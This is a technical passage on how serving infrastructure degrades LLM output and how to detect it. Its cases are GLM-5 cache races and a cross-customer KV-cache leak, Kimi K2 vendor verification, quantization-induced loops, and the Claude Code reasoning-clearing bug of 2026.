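Memory that passes from one request to another can also expose private data. On 26 October 2026, Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) disclosed such a case in a later model of the same family. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) reports that between 27 August and 9 September, 155 answers from Workers AI, Cloudflare's hosting service, contained text from other customers' requests.

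This leak depended on prompt length. Cloudflare had configured the model for 1,048,576 tokens, but the KV cache on its prefill servers had room for only 681,280, and all 155 answers were to prompts longer than that. Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch but assumed that SGLang would reject prompts that were too long, and the tests relied on status codes. But SGLang had a bug that exposed old cache pages. Engines normally let the next request overwrite a page because that is faster than erasing it first, so a page that hasn't been overwritten still holds the previous customer's data.

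In *Smaller, faster, safer* a few weeks earlier, Cloudflare had described measures to protect the cache that requests share. Gadi Evron, a security researcher at Knostic, reported the leak through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme. Users are likely to recognise a leak when they see a coherent passage from an unknown document, but when the text is garbled they are more likely to blame the model, even though another user's data may also be the cause.

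### The early read

Z.ai's other fault concerned HiCache, a part of SGLang that saves old caches so that later requests can reuse them. Most of an agent's prompt is history that the service has already processed, but GPU memory is too small to keep the cache for all of it. HiCache therefore copies the cache to slower memory or storage. LMSYS's *SGLang HiCache* (2025) describes several policies for when to copy it. When the conversation continues, the engine loads the cache back into the GPU.

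To save time, the engine starts computing before the load has finished. A model works through its layers in order, and each layer has its own part of the cache, so the engine can compute layer 1 while the data for layer 2 is still arriving. The GPU keeps two queues of work, called streams, one for loading and one for computing. Operations within a stream run in order, but one stream doesn't wait for another unless the program makes it wait. Z.ai's engine didn't guarantee that a layer's data had loaded before the computation used it.

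In this example, each layer takes 3 milliseconds to compute, and the data for layer 1 is ready at time 0. Loading a layer takes 2 milliseconds when the server is quiet and 5 when many requests share the connection.

| Layer | Quiet server: data arrives | Quiet server: computation starts | Busy server: data arrives | Busy server: computation starts | Busy server with the fix: computation starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
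| 2 | 2 ms | 3 ms | 5 ms | 3 ms | 5 ms |
| 3 | 4 ms | 6 ms | 10 ms | 6 ms | 10 ms |

The missing instruction has no effect on the quiet server, where the data always arrives in time, so no test there would reveal it. On the busy server, layers 2 and 3 both start before their data arrives and read whatever an earlier request left in that memory.

GLM-5 is particularly exposed to this because it uses sparse attention. For each new token, a small component called the indexer scores the earlier tokens, and attention reads only those with the highest scores. If the indexer's part of the cache hasn't arrived, the indexer scores leftover data and may select the wrong tokens, so the model can miss relevant text even if the main cache is complete.

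Z.ai inserted a synchronisation point just before the indexer, where the computing stream waits until the loading stream has delivered the indexer's data. In the example, the three layers then finish at 13 milliseconds instead of 9, but the result is correct. The engine waits only when the data is late, so the fix adds almost no delay on a lightly loaded server.

vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) describes a simpler design for moving cache data in the other direction, from the GPU to ordinary memory. The copy is in the model's own stream, so it runs in order with the computation, and the engine needs no extra instruction to keep the two from overlapping.

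### A related bug that crashed instead

Other GLM-5 operators had trouble with HiCache before Z.ai published its findings. In February 2026, PratikNarola1's *Fix: Cuda Graph + HiCache + Speculative Decoding Working Together* proposed a change to SGLang to fix crashes with this model. HiCache updates its table of cache locations while it loads data. If the GPU reads the table partway through an update, it may try to access memory it isn't allowed to use, and the engine stops with an error. The existing code already had a comment that loading should not overlap with the faster mode of running GPU operations, but nobody had acted on it.

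The crash was the lucky outcome. A wrong address that happens to be valid would have given the model wrong data without any error.

PratikNarola1 had run the correction for almost two weeks on four machines with eight GPUs each, with up to 150 simultaneous requests, and saw no failure. Another developer, who found that the error might appear only once every few hours, applied the change to a different version of SGLang and reported in March that the error had recurred. The two-week run evidently didn't cover the conditions on that installation. Part of the correction also exposed an older bug, which had stayed hidden because a faulty check had kept the fast mode switched off. Anthropic's workaround had hidden a compiler bug in much the same way.

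Z.ai concluded that prefill was the bottleneck behind both faults and introduced a scheme called LayerSplit to reduce the pressure there. Each GPU stores the cache for only some of the layers and sends it to the other GPUs shortly before they need it. With GLM-5.1, throughput rose by 10% to 132% for prompts of 40,000 to 120,000 tokens when 90% of the prompt was already cached. Less congestion should mean fewer late transfers. But LayerSplit also overlaps cache transfers with computation to hide the delay, so it depends on the kind of synchronisation that HiCache had lacked.

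### An alarm from speculative decoding

Z.ai looked for the rare bad answers among millions of good ones using a measurement its engine already produced through speculative decoding, a way to speed up generation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the full model checks all of them in one pass. Baseten, which hosts models and uses the technique with GLM-5, calls the percentage of proposed tokens that pass this check the acceptance rate. Large deployments increasingly use speculative decoding by default, according to vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026).

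In the standard version, if the draft gives a token the probability q and the full model gives it p, the full model accepts it with probability

min(1, p / q)

At the first rejection, the engine discards the rest of the proposal and draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability the draft had underestimated, in proportion to the shortfall. This keeps the output distribution the same as if the full model had worked alone. The average chance of acceptance is the sum of min(p, q) over the vocabulary, so it measures how much the two distributions overlap.

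Suppose the draft proposes three tokens at a time, and the full model accepts each one with probability a as long as it has accepted those before it. Each pass also yields one token from the full model itself, so the average number of tokens per pass, the acceptance length, is

1 + a + a² + a³

| Condition (invented values of a) | a | Acceptance length | Share of proposed tokens accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
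| Damaged context | 0.15 | 1.18 | 6% |
| Z.ai's lower limit | 0.29 | 1.40 | 13% |
| Ordinary text | 0.80 | 2.95 | 65% |
| Z.ai's upper limit | 0.98 | 3.88 | 96% |
| Loop | 0.99 | 3.94 | 98% |

Z.ai found that garbled text and rare characters coincided with a very low acceptance length. The draft model has learned to imitate the full model on ordinary text. When the cache is damaged, the full model's predictions probably become so strange that the draft model can't match them.

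Repeated text coincided with very high acceptance, which Z.ai attributed to degraded attention patterns. A model that can't find the relevant part of its context probably relies more on the text it has just written and starts to copy it. Earlier research on loops found that each copy makes the next more probable. Acceptance would then be high because even a weak draft can predict the next word of a sentence that has already appeared ten times. This kind of loop depends on the weights' tendency to copy as well as on the serving fault that triggers it, unlike the rows of exclamation marks that come from invalid numbers.

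Z.ai's monitor stops the generation if the acceptance length is below 1.4 after more than 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate exceeds 0.96. The engine has to count accepted tokens anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. It also works without anyone reading the user's text, which is an advantage for a company with privacy rules like Anthropic's.

### What the thresholds get wrong

Healthy text can also be easy or hard to predict. A coding agent may print a long table of zeros, generate hundreds of similar test records, or write out an existing file with one line changed. The draft can copy nearly all of this, so acceptance may rise above 0.96, and the monitor would cut off a correct answer. It could also cut off short, correct outputs if the upper limit has no minimum length. In ten passes the draft proposes 30 tokens, and a routine tool call in which the full model accepts 29 of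 them has an acceptance rate of 0.967.

Acceptance also depends heavily on the subject. matoujin, in *EAGLE3 acceptance rate varies significantly across prompt distributions*, tested GLM-5.1 with a separate draft model that proposed one token at a time. The full model often accepted 20% or more of the proposals on programming problems, but only 5 of 624, or 0.8%, on real business requests. With one proposed token per pass, these rates correspond to acceptance lengths of about 1.2 and 1.01. The business answers were capped at 64 tokens, too short for Z.ai's lower limit to apply, but the limit would stop longer answers with the same acceptance even if the server were working correctly. The figure of 1.4 makes sense only for a particular draft model, number of proposed tokens and mix of requests.

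The alarm can also miss real faults. A corrupted cache may lead to a fluent answer about the wrong file, with normal acceptance. The alarm can also be slow if the engine averages over the whole answer. Suppose an answer has 5,000 good tokens at three per pass and then turns to garbage at one per pass. About 6,700 garbled tokens have to follow before the average drops below 1.4. An average over the last hundred passes would drop much sooner.

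Better drafting also raises the normal acceptance length. For GLM-5.2, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists a series of improvements to the draft that ends at 5.47, apparently the average acceptance length. If 5.47 is typical, a request that has fallen to 2 is already far below normal, but a limit of 1.4 would let it continue.

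## Kimi K2, 2025 to 2026: the same weights on different hosts

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has open weights, so many companies run it on their own hardware and sell access to it. If two hosts run the same weights and receive the same requests, any consistent difference between their answers must come from their serving stacks. However, a host may run an altered copy of the weights, which could also change the answers.

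Moonshot AI complained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that K2's performance varied between hosts and that customers had no easy way to check it. The company's test covers tool calls, because agents can't work without them.

### Comparing tool calls

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* describes a test that sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. Half of the requests are public. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation of a testing program, the public requests average about 4,300 characters, and each comes with a list of tools. In one, a user talks in mystical terms about an AI-generated picture. The model could have searched the web or opened a page, but on Moonshot's service it did neither.

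The main measure is trigger similarity, which compares the requests on which the two services call a tool. If Moonshot's service calls a tool on m requests, the host on h, and both on b of the same ones, the score is

2b / (m + h)

This is the F1 score from statistics. The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of the host's tool calls that follow the required format.

Sampling is random, so even Moonshot's service doesn't score 100% against its own earlier run. It averages 84% with the version called K2-0905 and 76% with K2 Thinking, the reasoning version. At 84%, two runs disagree on roughly 400 of the 4,000 requests. Moonshot therefore accepts 80% for K2-0905 and 73% for K2 Thinking. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

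| Version | Host | Trigger similarity | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K2-0905 | Moonshot | baseline | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| K2-0905 | Fireworks | 80% or more | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% |
| K2-0905 | Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% |
| K2-0905 | Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| K2-0905 | Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 544 | 84.5% |
| K2 Thinking | Moonshot | baseline | 1,958 | 1,958 | 100% |
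| K2 Thinking | Together | 73% or more | 1,893 | 1,602 | 84.6% |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 68.1% | 3,657 | 3,037 | 83.0% |

Nebius called tools too rarely, while Chutes called them too often. Solving the formula for b gives about 485 for Nebius, so it called a tool on only 38% of the requests where Moonshot's service did. Chutes called tools on about 98% of those requests, but also on some 1,700 where Moonshot's service had called none. Moonshot gave no cause for either result.

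Six K2-0905 entries passed on trigger similarity but had schema accuracy of only 72% to 76%. Two of the six are the engines vLLM and SGLang, which Moonshot lists alongside the companies. Such close scores suggest a common cause, and a developer's work on vLLM points to one.

### Three faults between K2 and vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is a developer's account of trying to match Moonshot's results with version 0.11.0 of the engine. The first run went badly:

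| | Moonshot's service | vLLM, first run | vLLM, after the fixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |

The post's text gives 971 valid and 316 invalid calls after the fixes, but Moonshot's published results match the table.

The most damaging fault left out the last few tokens of the prompt. A chat template normally ends by opening the assistant's turn, which signals the model to start its reply. An engine turns this on with a setting called add_generation_prompt. K2's template function accepted the setting only through a catch-all for extra arguments. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the settings a function names explicitly, so it dropped this one without a warning. The prompt ended right after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting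 a structured reply.

The developer found this fault by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending it to a lower-level interface that doesn't apply a template. Most of the failures disappeared. Both runs used the same weights and engine, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template. Moonshot then named the setting explicitly, and the developer proposed changing vLLM to recognise standard settings that other models accept through a catch-all.

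Another fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. An assistant message that only calls a tool has no text, and vLLM converted this empty text into a list with one empty item. K2's template was written for plain text and printed the list itself into the prompt, so the model's earlier turn began with the code fragment `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`. Moonshot changed the template to check the type of content it receives.

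The last fault was in the parser, the code that extracts tool calls from the model's text. K2 is supposed to label its calls in the form "functions.search:2", and vLLM's parser split the label at the dot and took the tool's name from the second part. Sometimes the model wrote only "search:2", which has no dot, so the parser raised an error and discarded an otherwise correct call. The model had probably copied the short form from earlier calls in the conversation. Moonshot's service corrects such labels before the model sees them, and the company recommends that other hosts do the same.

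After the fixes, vLLM had a trigger similarity of 83.57%, almost the same as Moonshot's service gets when compared with itself. But the share of invalid calls had risen from 12% to 24%. The developer found that the model sometimes called tools that appeared in the conversation's history but weren't available for the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to allow only the available tools. At the time, vLLM had no equivalent.

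Moonshot's perfect schema accuracy therefore depends partly on the Enforcer. A missing Enforcer may also explain the scores of the other hosts at 72% to 76%, since Moonshot advises hosts to add constrained decoding.

### Why the later verifier tests long answers

In April 2026, Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, along with the model K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported strange benchmark scores since K2 Thinking came out, and that many of these cases came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's service now requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode, and checks that the customer's software sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request. The company then saw a stark difference between its own service and another host on a test called LiveBenchmark, and found similar differences at many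 other hosts, but did not publish the size of these differences.

The new verifier has six parts:

| Check | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-verification | Confirm that the host enforces the sampling settings |
| OCRBench | Five-minute test of image input |
| MMMU Pro | Test how the host prepares varied images |
| AIME2025 | Find cache bugs and quantization damage in long answers |
| K2VV ToolCall | The earlier tool-call test |
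| SWE-Bench | Full programming tasks for an agent |

The AIME test allows 98,304 tokens per answer, which is useful partly because long answers give a rare fault more chances to occur. If a cache fault ruins an answer once in every 50,000 tokens, it affects 1% of 500-token answers but 45% of 30,000-token answers. The test could still miss a fault that appears only under heavy load, like those in GLM-5's cache, if the host is lightly loaded at the time.

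Muller, Bich and colleagues (2026) explain in *KVarN* how quantization errors can also build up in the KV cache. In most tests of cache quantization, the model processes a long prompt in parallel and the engine compresses the results once. During decode, the model computes each new entry from already compressed entries, and the engine then compresses the new entry too, so small errors feed into later ones. With one 2-bit method, a Qwen model's score fell from 88.8% to 85.2% on short programming tasks, but from 61.1% to 40.0% on AIME 2024. The uncompressed model's answers averaged about 2,800 tokens on the programming tasks and 12,500 on AIME. The larger drop on the task with longer answers fits the explanation, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

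A short token limit also cuts off a loop before it becomes obvious. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-32B with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. With higher limits, the 16-bit model scored better, while the 2-bit version wrote far more but scored about the same. At 4,000 tokens, a tester would have seen that the 2-bit version was weaker, but would have seen much less of its repetition.

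### Does quantization cause loops?

Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Right On Q*, write the usual rule for turning a weight w into an N-bit integer q as

q = clamp(round(w / scale) + zero, 0, 2^N − 1)

where "clamp" moves anything outside the range from 0 to 2^N − 1 to the nearest end. The engine reverses this with the formula in which vLLM once added one by mistake. Four bits allow 16 values and two bits allow only four. With a 4-bit scale of 0.1, the weights 0.23 and 0.28 become 0.2 and 0.3. With two bits and a scale of 0.5, to cover a similar range, they become 0 and 0.5.

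Quantization to two or three bits can make loops much more common, at least in smaller models. Alimaskina and colleagues counted a loop when a sequence of 20 tokens appeared at least four times within 1,024 tokens. A 2-bit Qwen3-8B looped on 90% of problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, and the larger Qwen3-32B on 18%. Greedy decoding raised both figures. Zheng and colleagues found no repetitive errors on MATH-500 with the full-precision Qwen3-1.7B. Such errors affected 11.4% to 54.0% of the questions in 2-bit versions that existing methods had retrained to tolerate the low precision. Their method, which trains the 2-bit model on its own answers, reduced the figure to 2.4%.

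In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on comparing the next-token probabilities of 3-bit and 16-bit versions of a small reasoning model on the same text. The two versions differed most where the 16-bit model was already uncertain, and at those points the 3-bit model was especially likely to write "wait", "but" or "alternatively". The 3-bit model often found the right answer and then abandoned it, making this error 139 times on 500 questions, compared with 19 for the 16-bit model. Average reasoning length grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. Long, hesitant reasoning gives the model more chances to start repeating itself, though it is not yet a loop.

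Quantization doesn't necessarily make a very large model loop. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) tested a 122-billion-parameter model on 120 programming problems, and no answer looped until the token limit at either four or two bits. Each layer of this model contains 256 small networks called experts, and the model uses eight of them for each token. When Jha removed three quarters of the experts from the 2-bit version to save memory, 44 of the 120 answers looped until the limit. A host could therefore cause loops by removing parts of a model to cut costs, even if its quantization was harmless.

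The evidence against ordinary 4-bit quantization is weaker. Alimaskina and colleagues found that both Qwen3 models finished their reasoning at least 99.9% of the time in a 4-bit format called NVFP4, though average accuracy fell by 3.9 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a model scored 52.2% on a programming test in both 16-bit and 4-bit form, with answers of similar length. These results don't cover every 4-bit version, and Qwen's documentation lists two 4-bit models with repetition problems.

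Precision can also matter when the weights don't change. Some recent models replace part of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that the model updates at every token. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) compares the same models with this state stored in fp32 and in bf16. With bf16, the number of Qwen3.5-9B answers that reached the token limit rose from 118 to 223, and some never finished even with a limit of 128,000 tokens. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the number rose from 1 to 31, but nearly all of these finished when given a higher limit. Loops were rare in every model except Qwen3.5-9B. Earlier studies of rounding had not settled whether it could send a working model into a loop, but it appears to have done so in Qwen3.5-9B.

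Quantizing the KV cache can produce garbled text as well as loops. In one setup from *Block-GTQ* (2026), a Qwen model wrote "un pesticCNT pérdida Rencontre Rencontre pestic", while a Llama model showed almost no repetition.

### Statistical tests of whether two hosts match

A customer can also compare two hosts without deciding in advance which fault to look for. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question. If P(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) is the host's, the null hypothesis is

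P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

for every prompt in the test. The customer collects answers from both and counts how many characters match, position by position. The distance between the two samples is

D = (average matches within the reference answers) + (average matches within the host's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two groups)

For example, they asked Llama 3 8B to continue a paragraph about a book of film interviews. Two answers from the reference gave the publication year as 1981 and 1990, which match in two of four positions. The answers from the host Perplexity gave 1988 each time, so they match in all four. The average match between the two groups is 2.5, so D is 2 + 4 − 2 × 2.5 = 1. With many answers, D is close to zero if the distributions are the same. To decide how large a distance is suspicious, the test computes D many times between two samples from the reference.

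In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as quantization in a median of 77.4% of trials. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints, each a Meta Llama model served by one of nine companies. An endpoint passed if it matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights, and eleven matched neither. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Together's endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together, and they say no provider saw the results before publication.

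Later tests are meant to detect hosts that send only some requests to a cheaper model. According to the summary in *DiFR* (2025), *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the host, plus about 100 from a local copy. It checks how the host's tokens rank among the local model's predictions. If the host is running the same model, the ranks should be evenly spread.

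*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses a weakness of comparing a host with a single reference, which is that honest hosts use different settings. It runs the host's answers through a local copy of the model and measures how surprising each token is, as s = −log p. For each answer it computes

z = Σ(s − expected s) / √(Σ variance of s)

A different temperature shifts the scores of all the answers together, so the test first finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero, then counts the answers whose z is still above 3. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged ordinary honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of the answers came from the main substitute model, it detected the substitution in 33% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and the type of request. After TokenRhythm adjusted the two older tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings,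 neither detected anything in the cases where they could be compared with API-TAIL.

Even a good test of this kind would probably miss a fault as rare as those in Z.ai's stress test, because 200 requests would have only an 8% chance of including at least one bad answer.

### Bugs, settings and cheaper variants

A statistical difference doesn't show whether the host made a mistake. TokenRhythm classed 10 of the 37 endpoints it examined as special because they used roughly 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the temperature the customer requested. It also found that one model developer's own service apparently applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, which discourages the model from reusing tokens. Gao and colleagues found that only two of the nine companies they examined disclosed changes that could alter the output.

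Whether a fault counts as a serving bug depends on what the host intended and whether the weights are the same. vLLM's developers deliberately restricted which settings the engine passes on, but nobody intended K2 to receive an unfinished prompt, so that was a serving bug. A 4-bit copy of a model has deliberately altered weights, so if it loops, the host has chosen a poor variant, and the serving software may be working perfectly. Either the host or the customer can misuse the temperature setting. To find out which of them did, the customer needs the host's documentation, the exact settings or, as in vLLM's case, the text that reached the model.

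### What a failed tool call reveals about prose

A failed tool call is weak evidence that the same host will also output nonsense. vLLM's parser discarded readable calls to the right tool because a prefix was missing. The missing assistant turn was more serious because it also affected ordinary chat.

High scores don't rule out a serving bug either. The trigger score doesn't distinguish between endings without a tool call, so if Moonshot's service answers a question normally and another host prints a loop until it reaches the token limit, the two count as agreeing. Constrained decoding can also produce a valid call from a model whose predictions are damaged, so a host with perfect schema accuracy may still produce garbled prose.

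The faulty prompts in vLLM's broken first run often stopped the model from calling tools, but the figures suggest they did not send it into endless text. The verifier records whether each response ended in a normal stop, a tool call or some other way, which includes hitting the token limit. On Moonshot's two services, 35 and 40 of the 4,000 responses ended in some other way. In vLLM's first run, 44 did, while normal stops rose from about 2,700 to 3,705.

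## Claude Code, March to April 2026: repetition caused by the agent software

The Kimi K2 model worked, but it performed badly in vLLM because it received an unfinished prompt. Claude Code had a similar problem in spring 2026 that lasted much longer. From early March, users complained that Claude ignored instructions, took shortcuts and repeated its mistakes. On 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness; the weights and the inference layer were sound.

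| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less capable answers |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices |
| Instruction to write briefly | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3% drop on one evaluation |

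Of the three changes, only the history clearing involved a bug. The other two worked as intended but were poorly designed. All three left the model with less of its own writing to work from.

### Less reasoning and shorter notes

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with reasoning effort set to high by default. The model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster, so Anthropic made medium the default. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and the company restored the high default on 7 April.

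The brevity instruction was meant for Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. Later, engineers removed lines from the system prompt, which the harness sends with every request, and measured the effect of each removal on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation, which Anthropic did not name, showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The drop likely occurred because the text between tool calls stays in the history, where the model can use it as notes for later steps.

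InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports a Reddit user's claim that the brevity instructions were still there after Anthropic removed them. The user quotes the phrase "short and concise", which is not in the instruction Anthropic published, so it may come from a different line of the prompt.

### How the reasoning disappeared

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so the model can see why it made earlier edits and tool calls. Anthropic caches the prompt between requests but discards the cache after a period of inactivity, so a user who returns after an hour is charged for processing the whole history again. InfoQ reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, in which one new message in a 900,000-token conversation uses a significant share of the user's allowance.

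Anthropic's solution was to have the harness remove the old reasoning when the user came back. The cache was already gone by then, so changing the history would cause no extra processing, and the shorter prompt would take less compute. The harness was supposed to do this once and then keep new reasoning as usual.

The harness cleared the reasoning by sending a setting with its request. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context editing*, the value that Claude Code used keeps only the reasoning from the current turn. A turn starts with a message from the user and includes all the tool calls that the model makes in response. When the user sends another message, the reasoning from every earlier turn disappears. Because of the bug, the harness kept sending this setting with every request for the rest of the session.

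Here is an invented session, assuming that the reasoning cleared after the break was meant to stay cleared:

| Turn | What happens | Earlier reasoning the model should see | With the bug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The model fixes an error in a date function. The user then leaves for 70 minutes. | None yet | None yet |
| 2 | The user asks for a new report. The model works out that billing depends on the date function, so it makes a copy and changes only the copy. | None, cleared on purpose | None |
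| 3 | The user asks the model to tidy the code. | Turn 2 | None |
| 4 | The user says that billing is broken. The model finds the cause and starts to separate the functions again. | Turns 2 and 3 | None |
| 5 | Before it has finished, the user adds, "Keep it tidy." | Turns 2, 3 and 4 | None |

In turn 3, the model finds two nearly identical functions and no reason to have both, so it merges them and breaks billing. In turn 4, it has to rediscover the connection with billing. The message in turn 5 interrupts the work and starts a new turn, so the model loses even its reasoning about the repair in progress and may well merge the functions again.

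The record still contains the tool calls, their results and the visible messages, but not the reasons behind them. The model may read a file again because it no longer has the conclusion it drew from it, or try an approach that it had already rejected. A competent programmer given the same record might do the same. The model repeats work, in readable sentences, rather than repeating a phrase until the token limit. Users' corrections would also have made matters worse, because each one started a new turn and cleared more reasoning.

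The bug also defeated the purpose of the change. An engine can reuse a cached prompt only up to the point where the new request first differs from it, and on each new turn the bug removed reasoning that had been in the previous request. Anthropic believes the resulting cache misses explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

### How much lost reasoning matters

Experiments on other models suggest that the damage varies widely. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns and kept the actions and results, which is almost exactly what the bug did. They tested eight open-weight models on tasks with two to eight turns. One model's success rate fell by 51.3 percentage points, while another's rose by 3.9. Model size did not explain the difference. In the tool-call logs, the model sometimes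 looped, sometimes compensated for the loss and sometimes failed quietly.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, found that its M2 model did worse when client software failed to send the model's earlier reasoning back to it. The model's score fell slightly on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, from 69.4 to 67.2, but fell from 87 to 64 on Tau², which tests agents in conversations with a simulated user (MiniMax, 2025). *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning improved Qwen3 models' results on multi-turn tool use by only about 2% to 5%.

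In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that lost reasoning may do little harm. They ran two coding agents 9,400 times and deleted different parts of the history. Deleting reasoning usually did not change the number of tasks solved, as long as the material from the last two model calls stayed intact. Deleting tool results did more harm, and the agents then reread material up to 7.5 times as often as normal. Claude Code kept its tool results, so its users may have seen less rereading than that.

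In these experiments, the agents solved significantly fewer tasks in 19 of 42 comparisons when the researchers deleted material immediately, and in 5 of 42 when they delayed the deletion. Sending Claude Code a message in the middle of a task had a similar effect, because it triggered the removal of reasoning the model had just produced. The bug was therefore probably most harmful to people who often interrupted the agent.

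The lower effort setting may have added to the damage. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports that new reasoning matters more than old reasoning, and that keeping the old reasoning helps more when the model does no new reasoning. Between 26 March and 7 April, people using the default settings could have had less new reasoning and none of the old. Medium effort still allows some reasoning, so the comparison with the paper is only approximate.

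### Why Anthropic's checks missed the bug

The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own employees. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, which is longer than an ordinary test would wait. Some users regularly returned to such sessions, though Anthropic called this a corner case. Willison had 11 of them open when the postmortem came out, after closing dozens more, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

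Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic and changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers could therefore miss the bug even when they tested the same version customers used. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

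Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 missed it. The bug came from how Claude Code, the API (the interface through which programs send requests to Claude) and the model's reasoning worked together, so a reviewer who saw only one part could easily miss it.

Users supplied the missing evidence, and Anthropic credited those who had sent reports through the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. On 6 April, Cherny posted on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, asking users for the IDs of bad sessions, and one person replied with several. Nobody has published evidence that these sessions led to the fix four days later.

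Cherny was answering an analysis by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who had studied 6,852 session files. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports her finding that from late February into early March Claude had begun to read less before editing and to make more mistakes. InfoQ considers these symptoms a close match for Anthropic's three causes, but they began before any of the three, and about a month before the history-clearing bug. Cherny pointed to another change, on 9 February, that let the model decide how long to think.

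Nolan also quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, who had spent two frustrating weeks with Claude Code and wrote that it "repeats mistakes" even at maximum effort. His complaint fits the bug better than the lower default, which could not affect someone who had chosen the maximum. But users could not tell whether the harness had deleted reasoning or only hidden it, because Claude Code showed reasoning neither on the screen nor in the transcripts on their computers.

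### A working model with a faulty input

A test of the model alone can detect faulty weights or a faulty engine, but not a faulty input. These are the results that an investigator should have expected while the bug was active:

| Test | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary test prompts, sent straight to the model | Good answers |
| The same input on Anthropic's servers and on a trusted implementation | No consistent difference |
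| The exact input from a faulty turn | Forgetful behaviour on both |
| That input with the missing reasoning put back | Normal behaviour |

A reference run on the model alone would therefore have shown no fault. Anthropic was right that its inference layer was unaffected, but its users still had a product that didn't work properly. In the 2025 bugs, by contrast, the requests were sound and the servers were faulty. To find the 2026 fault, an engineer had to replay the input the model had actually received.

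A saved transcript would not have been enough to reproduce the fault. According to the documentation, the server clears the reasoning just before the prompt reaches the model, while the client keeps the complete history. An engineer who replayed that history without the clearing setting would have restored the model's reasoning, and the fault would not have appeared. The fault was still in the harness, because the server was only following the harness's settings. The current API response includes the number of turns of reasoning the server has cleared. In the invented session, that number would have shown that the server was clearing reasoning in turns 3, 4 and 5, when it should have done so only after the break.

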